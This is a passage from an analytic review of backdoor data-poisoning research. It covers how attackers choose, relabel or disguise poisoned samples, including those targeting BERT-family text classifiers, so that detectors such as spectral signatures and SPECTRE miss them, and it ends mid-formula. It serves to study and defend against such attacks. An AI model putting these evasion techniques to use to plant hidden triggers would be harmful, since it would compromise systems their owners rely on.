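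Poisoning more images helped the attack only a little against spectral signatures. With full access, going from 50 to 500 images raised the success rate from 18.7% to 24.2% after this defence, and from 91.8% to 98.4% without a defence. He et al. suggest that the extra images lie farther from the boundary, where they strengthen the attack but are easier to find.

### Larger datasets and other kinds of attack

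Boundary selection also helped attacks withstand defences on ImageNet-1k, which has more than 1.2 million photographs in 1,000 classes. It lowered the BadNets success rate from 92.5% to 90.2% without a defence, but raised it from 6.9% to 19.3% after spectral signatures and from 9.6% to 21.7% after Neural Cleanse. He and colleagues left out the forgetting-event search here because it would have taken too long.

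The ImageNet results are hard to interpret without the number of poisoned images. If the poisoning rate was again 0.2%, there were about 2,400, roughly twice as many as an average class contains. Spectral signatures assumes that poison is a minority within its label, so the test would reveal little about how well low-confidence selection hides a few samples. On GTSRB, the German traffic-sign set, the attack success rate after spectral signatures rose from 1.2% to 18.4%.

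The gains were smaller on CIFAR-100. Against the spectral signatures defence, boundary selection raised the attack success rate from 0.6% to 6.5% for BadNets and from 0.7% to 5.2% for Blend. At a poisoning rate of 0.2%, poisoned images would make up a sixth of those with the target label, compared with about 2% in CIFAR-10. A group that large is easier to detect with spectral signatures, even when it lies close to the clean images.

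He and colleagues tried two attacks in which the victim fine-tunes an existing network and the trigger has to work on only one source class. In the label-consistent attack, a clean-label method, boundary selection raised the success rate on CIFAR-10 from 0.8% to 12.1% after anti-backdoor learning and from 10.3% to 20.4% after fine-pruning. After spectral signatures, the success rate was about 87% with or without boundary selection. In Hidden Trigger, which adds a faint perturbation, boundary selection raised the success rate after fine-pruning from 11.7% to 14.3%. He and colleagues acknowledge that these success rates leave room for improvement.

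He and colleagues also tested three attacks in which the attacker controls training. The largest gains came with Wasserstein Backdoor, which already pulls poisoned samples towards the target class in latent space. On CIFAR-10, boundary selection raised its post-fine-pruning success rate from 20.8% to 28.3%. The gain was only 3.4 points for WaNet, which adds noise to its distortion in some triggered images. They think the noise may push boundary samples away from the boundary.

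### How close to the boundary is best

He and colleagues varied the threshold ε from 0.1 to 0.3 while keeping the number of poisoned images at 50. Without a defence, the BadNets success rate rose steadily with ε. With a defence, it was highest at intermediate values. The attack was weaker at 0.1, and the defences countered it more effectively at 0.25 and 0.3.

He and colleagues also ran a control with high-confidence images, whose scores for the true class and the target class differed by at least 0.9. Under the defences, low-confidence images did best, followed by random images and then high-confidence images. This ordering supports the idea that confidence matters. But if most training images have a gap of at least 0.9, as seems likely after 60 epochs, choosing randomly among them should give much the same result as choosing randomly from all the images. They don't say how many images met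 the threshold or how they chose among them.

An attacker who doesn't know whether the victim will use a defence might prefer one of the two compromises that He and colleagues tested. These are the BadNets results on CIFAR-10:

| Selection of 100 images | No defence | Spectral signatures | SPECTRE | Anti-backdoor learning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 99.9% | 0.5% | 0.9% | 16.8% |
| Boundary, gap up to 0.2 | 93.6% | 20.2% | 19.6% | 31.3% |
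| Gap between 0.07 and 0.25 | 96.3% | 18.8% | 17.5% | 29.6% |
| 70% boundary, 30% random | 98.5% | 17.5% | 16.4% | 27.7% |

The mixture recovers 4.9 of the 6.3 points that boundary selection loses without a defence, and gives up only about 3 points under each of these defences. For Blend, it recovers 2.4 of 3.2 points and gives up 2 to 4. Attackers can therefore easily reduce the loss of strength, so defenders shouldn't rely on it to deter boundary selection.

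### What the success rate after a defence measures

He and colleagues define concealment in latent space as the distance between poisoned samples and the centre of the target class, but in their comparisons they measure it by how well the attack still works after a defence is applied. They don't report how many poisoned images each detector caught, although they knew which images were poisoned.

The two measures can disagree because the success rate under a defence depends on both how many poisoned images remain and how strong each one is. At ε = 0.1, for example, that rate fell, although the two-disc model predicts that the samples nearest the boundary are the hardest to find. The detectors may have found more of them, or they may have found fewer but the remaining images made a weak attack.

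Other figures allow a rough estimate of how many poisoned images spectral signatures removed. Without a defence, 50 boundary samples gave a BadNets success rate of 91.8%, almost as high as 100 did. Removing half of the 100 images should therefore have left the attack strong. Since the success rate fell to 20.2%, the filter probably removed well over half. This estimate assumes that the remaining images were about as effective as the removed ones. The theory gives some reason to doubt that, since the samples that are hardest to detect may also be the least effective.

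Neural Cleanse examines the trained network, not the training set, so poisoned samples can't escape it by sitting among clean ones. Since low-confidence selection still helped the attack against this defence, boundary samples must also change the backdoor that the network learns. They may teach the network to combine the trigger with features that resemble the target class, which would make the trigger harder to reconstruct on its own, but He and colleagues didn't test this.

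He and colleagues ran the defences at their default settings, but a filter's result depends heavily on its cut-off. Spectral signatures and SPECTRE remove a fixed quota from each class, which the study set at 1.5 times the number of poisoned samples. If the quota is 150 images per class, a boundary sample ranked 160th survives, but a defender who removed 300 would catch it. Success rates at one setting don't show whether the poison ranks just below the cut-off, where a defender could catch it by discarding some extra clean images, or is so thoroughly mixed with the clean images that the detector fails.

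### Figures that disagree

Some results differ between the paper's main tables and the fuller ones in its appendix. For BadNets with boundary selection, the success rate after spectral signatures is 20.2% in one and 23.2% in the other, and after STRIP it is 23.7% and 26.2%. The rates for random selection are the same in both, and the differences are small compared with boundary selection's gains over random selection.

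The results for fine-pruning on CIFAR-100 are a more serious problem. For the three attacks that control training, with ResNet-18 as the network, the two tables give these success rates after the defence:

| Attack | Random, main | Random, appendix | Boundary, main | Boundary, appendix |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lira | 7.4% | 87.4% | 15.2% | 89.9% |
| WaNet | 6.7% | 86.7% | 11.3% | 89.3% |
| Wasserstein Backdoor | 19.2% | 89.2% | 26.1% | 92.1% |

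The success rates for random selection against fine-pruning differ by exactly 80, 80 and 70 points between the main table and the appendix, but their standard errors are identical, so a copying error seems likely. Fine-pruning stops most of these attacks in the main table but hardly affects them in the appendix. Boundary selection beats random selection by 4 to 8 points in the main table and by about 3 in the appendix, so these rows can't be used to judge the size of its advantage.

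### Defenders who know the method, and later work

Reviewers asked whether a simple filter on raw pixels would find the boundary samples, which can be ambiguous to a network without having unusual pixel values. He et al. removed every image more than a set distance from the average image of its class, which discarded about 12% of the training set. The BadNets success rate fell only from 93.6% to 90.7%, and the Blend rate from 86.5% to 84.2%.

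Another reviewer asked what would happen if the defender knew about boundary selection. In reply, He and colleagues said the defender could train a surrogate and check the confidence scores of the training images. They argued that removing all low-confidence images would harm training, because images near the boundary help the network learn where to place it, and that the attacker could respond with one of the compromises. They ran no experiment on either point.

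Discarding low-confidence images might remove only a small part of the CIFAR-10 training set. A threshold of 0.2 selected about 100 images for one target class. If the other classes are similar, discarding the equivalent images for all ten would remove at most about 1,000 of the 50,000. Finding the right images is harder, because the attacker has already added triggers and changed labels in the defender's data. A network trained on that data may have learned to give the poisoned images high confidence for the target class.

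All eight defences date from 2021 or earlier. No later study seems to have tested boundary-selected poison against newer detectors, and no published defence seems to be designed for it, though a brief search could have missed one. Wu and colleagues analyse sample selection, among other properties, in *BackdoorBench*, but the benchmark's 20 attacks don't include He and colleagues' method.

Research on selection still focuses mostly on attack strength. *A Set of Generalized Components to Achieve Effective Poison-only Clean-label Backdoor Attacks* (2025) describes current selection methods as overlooking stealth, although He and colleagues had published their method the year before. *Strategic Sample Selection for Improved Clean-Label Backdoor Attacks in Text Classification* (2025) judges stealth by whether clean accuracy stays the same, which doesn't show whether a detector could find the poisoned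 samples.

The closest successor is probably *The Eminence in Shadow*, which relabels boundary samples and also optimises the trigger to pull poisoned samples towards the ambiguous region between classes. He and colleagues had suggested combining selection with trigger design. Because the attack changes both at once, its overall success can't show how much choosing boundary samples contributes.

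## Choosing samples when the labels must stay correct

In a clean-label attack, the attacker can add the trigger only to samples that already belong to the target class, so the network can learn their labels largely without the trigger. *Boosting Clean-Label Backdoor Attacks on Graph Classification* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes the same problem in graph classifiers, where the ordinary structure of the target class overshadows the trigger.

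The attacker also has fewer samples to work with. Each CIFAR-100 class makes up 1% of the training set, so a clean-label attack that alters every image in the target class reaches a poisoning rate of only 1%.

### Why difficult images make the attack stronger

Suppose a network's confidence in the correct label is 0.99 for a clear picture of an airplane and 0.30 for a picture of one half hidden by fog. The losses are −ln 0.99 = 0.01 and −ln 0.30 = 1.20. Learning the trigger can therefore lower the loss by at most 0.01 if the attacker puts it on the clear picture, but by up to 1.20 if the attacker puts it on the foggy one.

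A simple model with two classes shows how this affects the backdoor. Let *m* be the lead that an image's content gives "airplane" in raw outputs, and *w* the amount the trigger adds to it. The confidence in "airplane" is then

*p* = 1/(1 + exp(−*m* − *w*)),

and the loss on an airplane picture changes with *w* at a rate of *p* − 1. Before the network has learned the trigger, *w* is 0 and this rate is −0.01 for the clear picture and −0.70 for the foggy one. The foggy picture therefore pushes *w* up 70 times as hard.

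If the network recognises a truck with a confidence of 0.99, *w* must exceed 4.6 to change the predicted label to "airplane". Training on the foggy picture keeps increasing *w* for most of the way to 4.6, since the network's confidence on that picture is still only 0.76 when *w* is 2.

A dirty-label attacker could put the trigger on the truck and relabel it "airplane", which gives a loss of 4.6. According to *Wicked Oddities* (Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025), dirty-label attacks are strong because the poisoned images share few features with the target class, so the network has to rely on the trigger. A clean-label attacker can get part of the same effect by choosing target-class images that look unlike the rest of their class.

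Easy images can still be useful to the attacker, because early in training the network can't yet classify airplanes reliably and even clear pictures have a high loss. This may be why clean-label attacks on randomly chosen images work at all.

### Ranking the target class by difficulty

Gao, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Not All Samples Are Born Equal*, proposed measuring a sample's difficulty by its loss, the length of its gradient, or its number of forgetting events. Xia and colleagues had already used forgetting events for dirty-label attacks. The attacker trains a surrogate model on the full labelled dataset, ranks the target-class images by one of the three measures, and poisons the hardest.

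In *A Set of Generalized Components to Achieve Effective Poison-only Clean-label Backdoor Attacks*, Wu, Sun and colleagues compared all three measures with random selection and with their own method. They poisoned 500 images in CIFAR-10, a tenth of the target class, and 100 in CIFAR-100, a fifth of the class. These are the attack success rates without a defence:

| Selection | CIFAR-10, patch | CIFAR-10, Blend | CIFAR-100, patch | CIFAR-100, Blend |
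|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 37.2% | 53.4% | 7.5% | 40.5% |
| Loss | 52.7% | 59.4% | 17.8% | 46.6% |
| Gradient length | 52.6% | 58.5% | 25.3% | 53.0% |
| Forgetting events | 71.7% | 71.1% | 59.4% | 63.1% |
| Forgetting events and class variety, best version | 82.1% | 84.9% | 80.5% | 73.5% |

Loss and gradient length gave similar results on CIFAR-10, probably because both depend mainly on the surrogate's confidence in the correct label at one moment. A fully trained network has a loss near zero on most images, so loss is of little use for ranking them. Forgetting events are counted over the whole of training, so they still show which images were hard to learn.

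The method in the last row also considers which wrong classes the surrogate chose. Wu, Sun and colleagues count each image's forgetting events separately for each wrong class, and give less weight to mistakes that are common across the target class. In one version, the weight for a wrong class is 1 minus its share of the summed logarithms of the counts. If the surrogate mistook airplanes for ships 1,000 times and for frogs 10 times, and made no other mistakes, each ship mistake would count 0.26 and each frog mistake 0.74. This favours images that the surrogate mistook for unusual classes over the many airplanes that look a little like ships.

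Which of the four tested versions of the weighting worked best depended on the trigger and dataset. With the patch on CIFAR-10, their results ranged from 68.7% to 82.1%, and the weakest did worse than selecting samples by forgetting events alone. An attacker who couldn't test all four would probably gain less than the last row suggests.

### Matching the images to the trigger

Wu, Sun and colleagues also choose images in which a person is unlikely to notice the trigger. When the trigger is a black patch, they look for images that are already dark where the patch will go. For a trigger that covers the whole image, they compare each image's edges and textures before and after adding it, and keep the images that change least.

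They then redesign the trigger. Because people notice changes in green more than changes in blue, they move some of the strength of a Blend overlay from the green channel to the blue one. With 500 poisoned CIFAR-10 images and no defence, the components had these effects:

| Components used | Patch | Blend |
|---|---|---|
| None | 20.5% | 53.4% |
| Difficult images | 70.0% | 70.7% |
| Redesigned trigger | 38.7% | 60.5% |
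| Difficult images and redesigned trigger | 86.2% | 84.1% |
| Both, plus images that hide the trigger | 77.7% | 77.5% |

Choosing images that best hide the trigger from people lowered the attack success rate by 7 to 9 percentage points, because those images aren't always the hardest for the network to classify. They also don't necessarily hide the trigger from a detector.

In a separate test at a poisoning rate of 3%, combining difficult images with the redesigned patch gave a success rate of 87.5% without a defence, compared with 18.8% for the original attack. After activation clustering, the rates were 68.0% and 18.0%. Anti-backdoor learning reduced the improved attack's rate to 1.6%. It also reduced the improved Blend attack's rate to 1.8%, compared with 15.1% for the original Blend attack. Anti-backdoor learning looks for samples whose loss falls unusually fast, so it may find a trigger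 more easily when the trigger is easier to learn.

### An attacker who supplies only one class

The rankings by loss, gradient length and forgetting events all require labelled images from every class. Nguyen and colleagues consider an attacker who has images from only the target class, such as someone who sends photographs of their own face to a company building a face-recognition system. This attacker can't train an ordinary surrogate because they have no images from other classes for it to distinguish from the target class.

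Their first method uses a network that someone else has already trained on general images. The attacker computes a latent vector *z* for each target-class image and measures the distance between two images by

*d*(*x*ᵢ, *x*ⱼ) = 1 − cos(*z*ᵢ, *z*ⱼ).

An image's score is its average distance to its *k* nearest neighbours in the class, with *k* = 50 in the main tests. The attacker poisons the images with the highest scores. A seaplane photographed from below, for example, scores higher than an airplane that looks like 50 others. On one CIFAR-10 class, the score correlated at 0.50 with a difficulty measure from a classifier trained on all ten classes, so the attacker can find many of the same images without access to the other nine.

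The second method trains a surrogate to tell the target class from unrelated images. Nguyen and colleagues took the unrelated images from Tiny ImageNet and either kept their separate labels or merged them into a single "other" class. They then ranked the target-class images by loss.

The next table gives attack success rates against an undefended ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10 with 500 poisoned images. The SIG trigger overlays a faint wave pattern on the image.

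| Selection | Patch | Blend | SIG |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 45.0% | 37.6% | 60.5% |
| Network pretrained with labels | 92.1% | 60.9% | 85.4% |
| Network pretrained without labels | 91.7% | 52.9% | 80.6% |
| Surrogate with unrelated classes | 81.3% | 56.9% | 80.8% |
| Surrogate with one "other" class | 80.8% | 57.3% | 79.1% |

When the network was pretrained on labelled images, 250 selected images gave a stronger attack than 1,000 random ones for all three triggers. Clean accuracy stayed within about half a percentage point of its level with random selection.

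The gains were smaller on German traffic signs, which don't look much like the photographs used for pretraining. Poisoning 300 signs raised the patch attack's success rate from 6.1% to at most 21.3%, and the SIG attack's from 48.7% to at most 58.9%. Choosing samples with the surrogate trained with separate unrelated classes sometimes worked worse than choosing them at random on these signs, so this approach depends on how well the outside images match the task.

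Nguyen and colleagues also compared their methods with selection by loss using all ten CIFAR-10 classes. For the Blend trigger, they list 66.5% for the network pretrained without labels and 58.2% for selection by loss. But elsewhere they give 66.5% as the result for 1,000 poisoned images and 52.9% as the result for 500. The comparison therefore doesn't show that their method is better with this trigger, but it suggests that an attacker can do nearly as well without the other nine classes.

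Difficult images also improve attacks with a specially designed trigger. *Narcissus* (Zeng, Pan and colleagues, 2023) optimises its trigger using only target-class samples and public images from outside the task. It already worked with fewer than 0.5% of the target class poisoned. When Nguyen and colleagues ran it with 25 poisoned CIFAR-10 images and no defence, the success rate was 13.1% with easy images, 56.2% with random ones and 89.7% with difficult ones. Wu, Sun and colleagues combined *Narcissus* with their own ranking and report 96.1% success with only two poisoned images, for a single target class.

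### Results against defences

Nguyen and colleagues tested several defences that either change how the network is trained or repair it afterwards. The table gives the attack's success rates after each defence, both for samples chosen at random and for samples chosen using a pretrained network.

| Defence | Patch, random | Patch, difficult | Blend, random | Blend, difficult |
|---|---|---|---|---|
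| Anti-backdoor learning | 16.6% | 68.0% | 28.8% | 35.5% |
| Pruning of unusually sensitive channels | 13.1% | 85.8% | 28.9% | 49.3% |
| Fine-tuning with FT-SAM | 31.5% | 74.1% | 31.4% | 39.7% |
| Reconstructive neuron pruning | 20.7% | 23.1% | 42.6% | 52.4% |

Much of the gain could come from the attack being stronger to begin with. The result for anti-backdoor learning also conflicts with tests by Wu, Sun and colleagues, where this defence cut the success rate of attacks using difficult images to 14% or less. Those tests used a different ranking and different triggers, and nobody seems to have tested which difference matters.

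Nguyen and colleagues also tested IBD-PSC, a detector that scales the network's weights and checks how its predictions change. Against the patch attack, it distinguished triggered inputs from clean ones almost perfectly, whether the attacker poisoned random or difficult images. Against the Blend attack, it rated a triggered input as more suspicious than a clean one 86% of the time when the poisoned images were random, but only 52% of the time, barely better than guessing, when a pretrained network selected them.

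### Selecting texts by confidence

*Strategic Sample Selection for Improved Clean-Label Backdoor Attacks in Text Classification*, by Kirci and Gursoy, uses confidence scores directly. The attacker fine-tunes a surrogate, by default the language model BERT, on the whole training set and records its confidence in the correct label for every text in the target class. Three rules then choose what to poison:

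- Minimum takes the texts with the lowest confidence.
- Above50 takes the texts closest to 0.5 from above, which the surrogate classifies correctly but only just.
- Below50 takes the texts closest to 0.5 from below, which it narrowly gets wrong.

If an attacker could poison one of four positive film reviews with scores of 0.03, 0.46, 0.52 and 0.98, Minimum would pick the first, Below50 the second and Above50 the third, while no rule would pick the last.

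Kirci and Gursoy used two sets of film reviews (IMDB and SST2) and a set of hateful and clean comments. The triggers were an inserted sentence, a rare word such as "cf", a rewrite in Biblical style, and a fixed sentence structure. They poisoned 2% of each training set and trained four kinds of victim model (BERT, RoBERTa, DistilBERT and an LSTM, which is an older and much smaller design). The success rates below are averages over the 12 combinations of dataset and trigger, with no defence applied.

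| Victim | Random | Minimum | Above50 | Below50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | 42.1% | 72.0% | 64.1% | 57.6% |
| RoBERTa | 19.2% | 61.4% | 32.6% | 32.5% |
| DistilBERT | 49.3% | 76.0% | 63.9% | 64.7% |
| LSTM | 58.1% | 61.3% | 60.4% | 57.7% |
| All four | 42.2% | 67.7% | 55.2% | 53.1% |

Minimum had the highest success rate in 24 of the 48 tests. Kirci and Gursoy conclude that the best texts to poison are those the surrogate confidently misclassifies. This fits the argument from the loss, because a positive review with a confidence of 0.03 has a loss of 3.5, close to that of a relabelled sample in a dirty-label attack.

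Some of Minimum's lead over random selection may come from failed training runs. With random selection, one RoBERTa model had a clean accuracy of 49.9% on SST2, no better than guessing, and an attack success rate of zero. Several models trained on the comments had a success rate of zero and exactly 86.0% clean accuracy, which suggests that they gave every comment the same label. Without the seven tests in which either method had a success rate of zero, Minimum's lead falls from 25.5 percentage points to 20.6.

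The selection transfers well between the three transformer models, but not from the LSTM to the others. On IMDB, with the inserted sentence as the trigger, a RoBERTa victim classified 86% to 91% of triggered reviews as the target class when the attacker's surrogate was a transformer, and 5% when it was an LSTM.

Kirci and Gursoy also compared Minimum with BITE, an attack designed for correctly labelled text that adds several trigger words step by step. Averaged over the four triggers, Minimum did better on both sets of film reviews and worse on the comments. Kirci and Gursoy didn't test any defences. People checking the data might notice the samples Minimum chooses, because a review labelled "positive" that BERT classifies as negative with high confidence may be mislabelled or look mislabelled.

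### Why low confidence works differently here

In dirty-label boundary sampling, low confidence costs some strength and makes the poison harder to find. In a clean-label attack, it makes the attack stronger. The difference comes from the label the sample carries during training:

| Poisoned image | Confidence in the label it carries | Loss |
|---|---|---|
| Typical truck, relabelled "airplane" | 0.01 | 4.6 |
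| Truck near the boundary, relabelled "airplane" | 0.50 | 0.69 |
| Airplane near the boundary, label unchanged | 0.50 | 0.69 |
| Typical airplane, label unchanged | 0.99 | 0.01 |

The two boundary samples have the same loss, but the dirty-label attacker could have chosen a typical sample with a much higher loss, while a typical sample would have given the clean-label attacker almost none. This fits the drop in strength that He and colleagues measured in undefended dirty-label attacks. In Kirci and Gursoy's tests, which had only two classes, Above50 and Below50 also selected samples near the boundary and strengthened the attack by 13.0 and 10.9 percentage points on average.

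The effect on concealment should also reverse. A truck relabelled as an airplane is closer to the real airplanes if it comes from near the boundary than if it is a typical truck. When the labels must stay correct, the attacker instead picks unusual airplanes, which are farther from the other airplanes than typical ones are. The pretrained-network method selects images that are far from their neighbours, which should help a detector that looks for outliers.

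Nguyen and colleagues' results neither confirm this nor rule it out. In the patch attack, spectral signatures removed 58.0% of the poisoned images when they were difficult ones and 32.8% when they were chosen at random. In the Blend attack, it removed 53.2% of the difficult images and 75.6% of the random ones. It also discarded about half of the clean images in every case, and discarding that share of all images at random would have removed about half of the poison. Activation clustering found no poisoned images under any of the selection methods. A test with a much lower false positive rate would show more clearly whether difficult images stand out.

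### When the victim prefers uncertain samples

Active learning reduces the number of samples people have to label. A model scores a large pool of unlabelled samples, people label those with the least certain predictions, and the model trains on them before the next round of selection. A victim who uses active learning therefore selects the same kind of uncertain sample that a clean-label attacker prefers.

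The rule that chooses the samples is called an acquisition function. One common choice is entropy,

*H* = −Σₖ *p*ₖ·ln *p*ₖ,

which is high when the model spreads its confidence over many classes. Scores of 0.97, 0.02 and 0.01 give an entropy of 0.15, and scores of 0.40, 0.35 and 0.25 give 1.08. Two other functions choose the samples with the lowest top score ("least confidence") or the smallest gap between the top two scores ("margin").

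*Selection-Based Vulnerabilities* (Zhi, Wang and colleagues, 2025) presents an attack on this process. The attacker can read the victim's current model and alter some of the new images before they enter the pool, but can't influence the labelers. The attack has to be clean-label because the labelers will give each image its correct label.

The attacker starts with target-class images that already have high entropy. Adding the trigger can lower an image's entropy by making the model more certain about it, so the attacker creates many slightly noisier, blurrier or brighter versions, adds the trigger to each, and keeps the one with the highest entropy. Repeating this up to 15 times makes the model more likely to choose the image.

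Zhi and colleagues built the pool from distorted CIFAR-10 test images that the model misclassified. They poisoned 0.5% of the pool with the SIG trigger, and the victim labelled 10% of the pool over ten rounds. The success rates are from the final model, with no defence.

| Acquisition function | Poisoned images chosen, before → after optimisation | Attack success rate, before → after optimisation |
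|---|---|---|
| Random | 7.6% → 8.6% | 14.6% → 16.4% |
| Margin | 14.6% → 35.5% | 21.0% → 30.0% |
| Entropy | 29.1% → 89.4% | 29.7% → 43.7% |
| Least confidence | 28.5% → 95.8% | 27.1% → 48.2% |

With a pool of 10,000 images, 50 were poisoned and the victim labelled 1,000. Random choice would pick about five of the poisoned images, while least confidence picked about 48, so they made up 4.8% of the newly labelled data instead of 0.5%. When Zhi and colleagues forced the victim to choose every poisoned image in the first round, the success rate was 46.0%, about the same as with entropy or least confidence after optimisation.

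In one test with a different clean-label trigger, the attack's success rate stayed around 10% even when the victim chose every poisoned image.

The attack also depends on access to the victim's own model. When Zhi and colleagues optimised the images on a model with a different architecture, or the same architecture but a different random starting point, the victim chose them about as often as random selection would. They found that models with similar accuracy disagree about which images have high entropy. Boundary selection transferred much better in He and colleagues' tests, but their attacker only needed a similar set of images to be useful, whereas Zhi and colleagues' attacker needs the victim's own ranking to select particular images.

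Zhi and colleagues suggest that victims could randomise or combine acquisition functions, or check the chosen samples for anomalies before training, but they didn't test either defence. Choosing some samples at random would reduce the attacker's advantage, though the victim would have to label more images for the model to learn as much.

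## Hiding poisoned samples through triggers, labels and cover samples

Attackers can also hide poisoned samples by changing the trigger or the labels, regardless of which images they poison. Each change weakens a signal that some defence relies on. *Rethinking Backdoor Attacks* (2023) argues that every defence must make assumptions about the data or the attack, because the task of finding backdoored examples is ill-defined without them. Inspecting images by eye relies on the trigger being visible, while the spectral signatures defence relies on poisoned samples being separated from clean ones in latent space. An attack can break one of these assumptions without breaking the other.

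### Faint and image-specific triggers

Most triggers are designed so that people won't notice them. In *BackdoorBench*, Wu and colleagues sort 16 attacks by trigger and class the triggers of 11 as invisible. These include faint overlays and slight distortions of the whole image.

Some attacks also generate a different pattern for each image, so Neural Cleanse has no common trigger to reconstruct. In *Density-aware Sample-specific Attack* (2026), networks backdoored with image-specific triggers stayed below Neural Cleanse's alarm threshold on all three datasets tested. STRIP also failed to distinguish triggered inputs from clean ones.

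A trigger that people can't see may still be obvious in latent space. In *Revisiting the Assumption of Latent Separability for Backdoor Defenses*, Qi, Xie and colleagues (2022) poisoned 150 CIFAR-10 images with ISSBA, an attack that adds a different invisible pattern to each image. The defence SPECTRE removed all 150, and the attack success rate fell from 95.3% without a defence to 1.0%. With Adaptive-Patch, whose small patches are easier to see, SPECTRE removed none of the 150 relabelled images, and the attack still succeeded 94.8% of the time. A change of a few brightness levels can move an image a long way in latent space if the network has learned to respond strongly to that change.

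Faint triggers are also harder for a network to learn. The spectral signatures defence removed only 63.5% of the ISSBA images, but the attack succeeded just 1.1% of the time with the roughly 55 that remained. With no defence, 50 images with an ordinary Blend overlay gave a success rate of 69.7%.

Sample selection can make up for much of this weakness. *A Set of Generalized Components to Achieve Effective Poison-only Clean-label Backdoor Attacks* tests a faint trigger that reduces the number of shades in the blue channel. With the trigger in 500 correctly labelled CIFAR-10 images and no defence, the attack succeeded 1.4% of the time when the images were chosen at random and 74.4% when they were chosen by forgetting events.

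### How cover samples blur the clusters

A cover sample is a training image that carries the trigger but keeps its correct label. Tang and colleagues take cover samples from particular classes so that the trigger works on only one source class. Qi and colleagues instead add the trigger to images from all classes and randomly choose which ones to relabel. They call the relabelled images payload samples.

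A two-class example shows what this does to the trigger. Suppose a truck's content gives "truck" a lead of *m* over "airplane" in raw outputs, and the trigger adds *w* to "airplane". The confidence in "airplane" is

*p* = 1/(1 + exp(*m* − *w*)).

If every triggered truck has the label "airplane", a larger *w* always lowers the loss. If a share η of them keep the label "truck", the average loss is

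−(1 − η)·ln *p* − η·ln(1 − *p*),

which is lowest at *p* = 1 − η. With equal numbers of payload and cover samples, the best *w* equals *m*, so the trigger only brings a truck level with an airplane. To fit the labels any better, the network has to use details of individual images. These details differ from image to image, so the payload samples have less in common and are less likely to form a compact group.

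The drawback is a weaker attack, because a triggered truck also has only about an even chance of being classified as the target class at test time. When Qi and colleagues used the same trigger in training and testing, with 150 payload and 150 cover samples, the success rate was 52.1%. This is close to the 50% expected from the example, but the match may be partly luck because real images vary in *m*.

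To recover the lost strength, the attacker uses a weaker trigger in training than at test time. Adaptive-Blend divides the overlay into 16 pieces. It adds a random half of them to each training image at 15% opacity, and all 16 to each test image at 20%. In the example, if *m* and *w* are both 4.6, doubling the trigger's effect raises *p* from 0.5 to 0.99. The random pieces also make the payload samples less alike. Adaptive-Patch gives each training image one of four faint patches and each test image two opaque ones. It uses two cover samples for every payload sample, so the attacker must alter 450 images to plant 150 payload samples.

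Qi and colleagues tested each part of Adaptive-Blend against SPECTRE on CIFAR-10:

| Attack with 150 payload samples | Success rate, no defence | Payload samples SPECTRE removed | Success rate after SPECTRE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain Blend | 89.0% | 96.4% | 5.7% |
| Partial triggers only | 89.0% | 67.3% | 9.1% |
| Cover samples only | 52.1% | 28.0% | 32.5% |
| Both | 76.5% | 6.9% | 69.0% |

The cover samples account for most of the concealment, and the partial triggers restore much of the attack's strength. With 200 cover samples, SPECTRE removed no payload samples, so adding more could only weaken the attack. At 450, the success rate without a defence had fallen to 56.5%.

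### Results against detectors of latent groups

Each cell in the next table gives the share of payload samples removed, followed by the attack success rate after retraining on the filtered data. All attacks used 150 payload samples.

| Detector | Blend | ISSBA | Adaptive-Blend | Adaptive-Patch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spectral signatures | 53.8% / 58.6% | 63.5% / 1.1% | 13.3% / 62.0% | 10.0% / 93.1% |
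| Activation clustering | 0% / 87.8% | 0% / 95.3% | 0% / 76.0% | 0% / 97.5% |
| SCAn | 0% / 87.8% | 91.8% / 0.9% | 0% / 78.2% | 0% / 97.5% |
| SPECTRE | 96.4% / 5.7% | 100% / 1.0% | 6.9% / 69.0% | 0% / 94.8% |

None of the four detectors weakened either adaptive attack much. But activation clustering and SCAn also missed every plain Blend sample, so cover samples gave an attacker using Blend no advantage against those two.

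Silhouette scores for the split between payload and clean samples were 0.26 for Blend, 0.39 for ISSBA, 0.11 for Adaptive-Blend and 0.09 for Adaptive-Patch. The two groups still differed when Qi and colleagues used the samples' true identities to fit the best linear boundary between them, but the detectors had to find that separation without knowing which samples were poisoned.

Concealment also got much worse when the number of payload samples grew to 1,000. Qi and colleagues suggest that with so many, the trigger becomes statistically significant and the network learns a strong response to it despite the cover samples.

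### Labels that spread the probability

In *HaS-Nets*, Ali, Nepal and colleagues (2020) label poisoned samples with probabilities spread over all classes instead of assigning each sample to a single class. With *N* classes, the target class gets probability *c* and every other class gets (1 − *c*)/(*N* − 1). For ten classes and *c* = 0.4, the other nine get about 0.067 each, so the target class still has the highest probability.

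This weakens the signal of unusual certainty. With ordinary labels, training keeps pushing triggered images further from the decision boundary, because the loss goes on falling as the confidence approaches 1. With a spread label, the loss is lowest when the confidence equals *c*. The target class then leads each of the others by

ln(*c*(*N* − 1)/(1 − *c*))

in raw outputs, which is 1.8 for *c* = 0.4 and ten classes. A confidence of 0.99 would need a lead of 6.8. The network therefore has less reason to learn an extreme response to the trigger. Cover samples have a similar effect, but they spread the labels over different images instead of within one.

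"Low confidence" has a different meaning here than in boundary selection, where it describes a surrogate's prediction on a clean image before the attack, and the poisoned copy gets an ordinary label. In this case the attacker can start from any image and trains the victim's network to have low confidence in the triggered version.

Ali and colleagues poisoned 600 CIFAR-10 images this way. Without a defence, the attack's success rate was above 90% when *c* was above 0.3, but low at 0.2. They report a 99% success rate against STRIP, which relies on triggered inputs producing steady, confident predictions. A detector that probes finished networks with ten test patterns flagged only one of eight backdoored networks.

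Results against gradient shaping, which limits the size of training updates and adds noise to them, were mixed. On a simple network, the spread labels raised the attack's success rate from 10–20% to about 63%. On a convolutional network, ordinary labels usually worked better, because the noise drowned out the smaller updates from the spread ones. Spread labels alone failed against Februus, which finds the image region that most influences the prediction and paints over it, so Ali and colleagues added a second trigger that takes effect when Februus removes the first.

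They plotted latent representations from a layer of only three neurons, and the poisoned samples mixed with the clean ones. The four defences they tested didn't include spectral signatures or activation clustering, so the plots are weak evidence about detectors that work in hundreds of dimensions.

The attack also needs a victim who accepts probabilities as labels. If every clean image is labelled with a single class, a defender can find the poisoned images by listing those labelled with probabilities. A system that acts only on confident predictions, such as the face recogniser with a 0.85 threshold in Chen and colleagues' tests, would also ignore a triggered face recognised with a confidence of 0.4.

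### Reducing latent distance directly

An attacker who controls training can make latent concealment part of the objective. If *h*(*x*) is the latent vector of an image and μ is the average vector of the target class, the attacker can train the network to minimise

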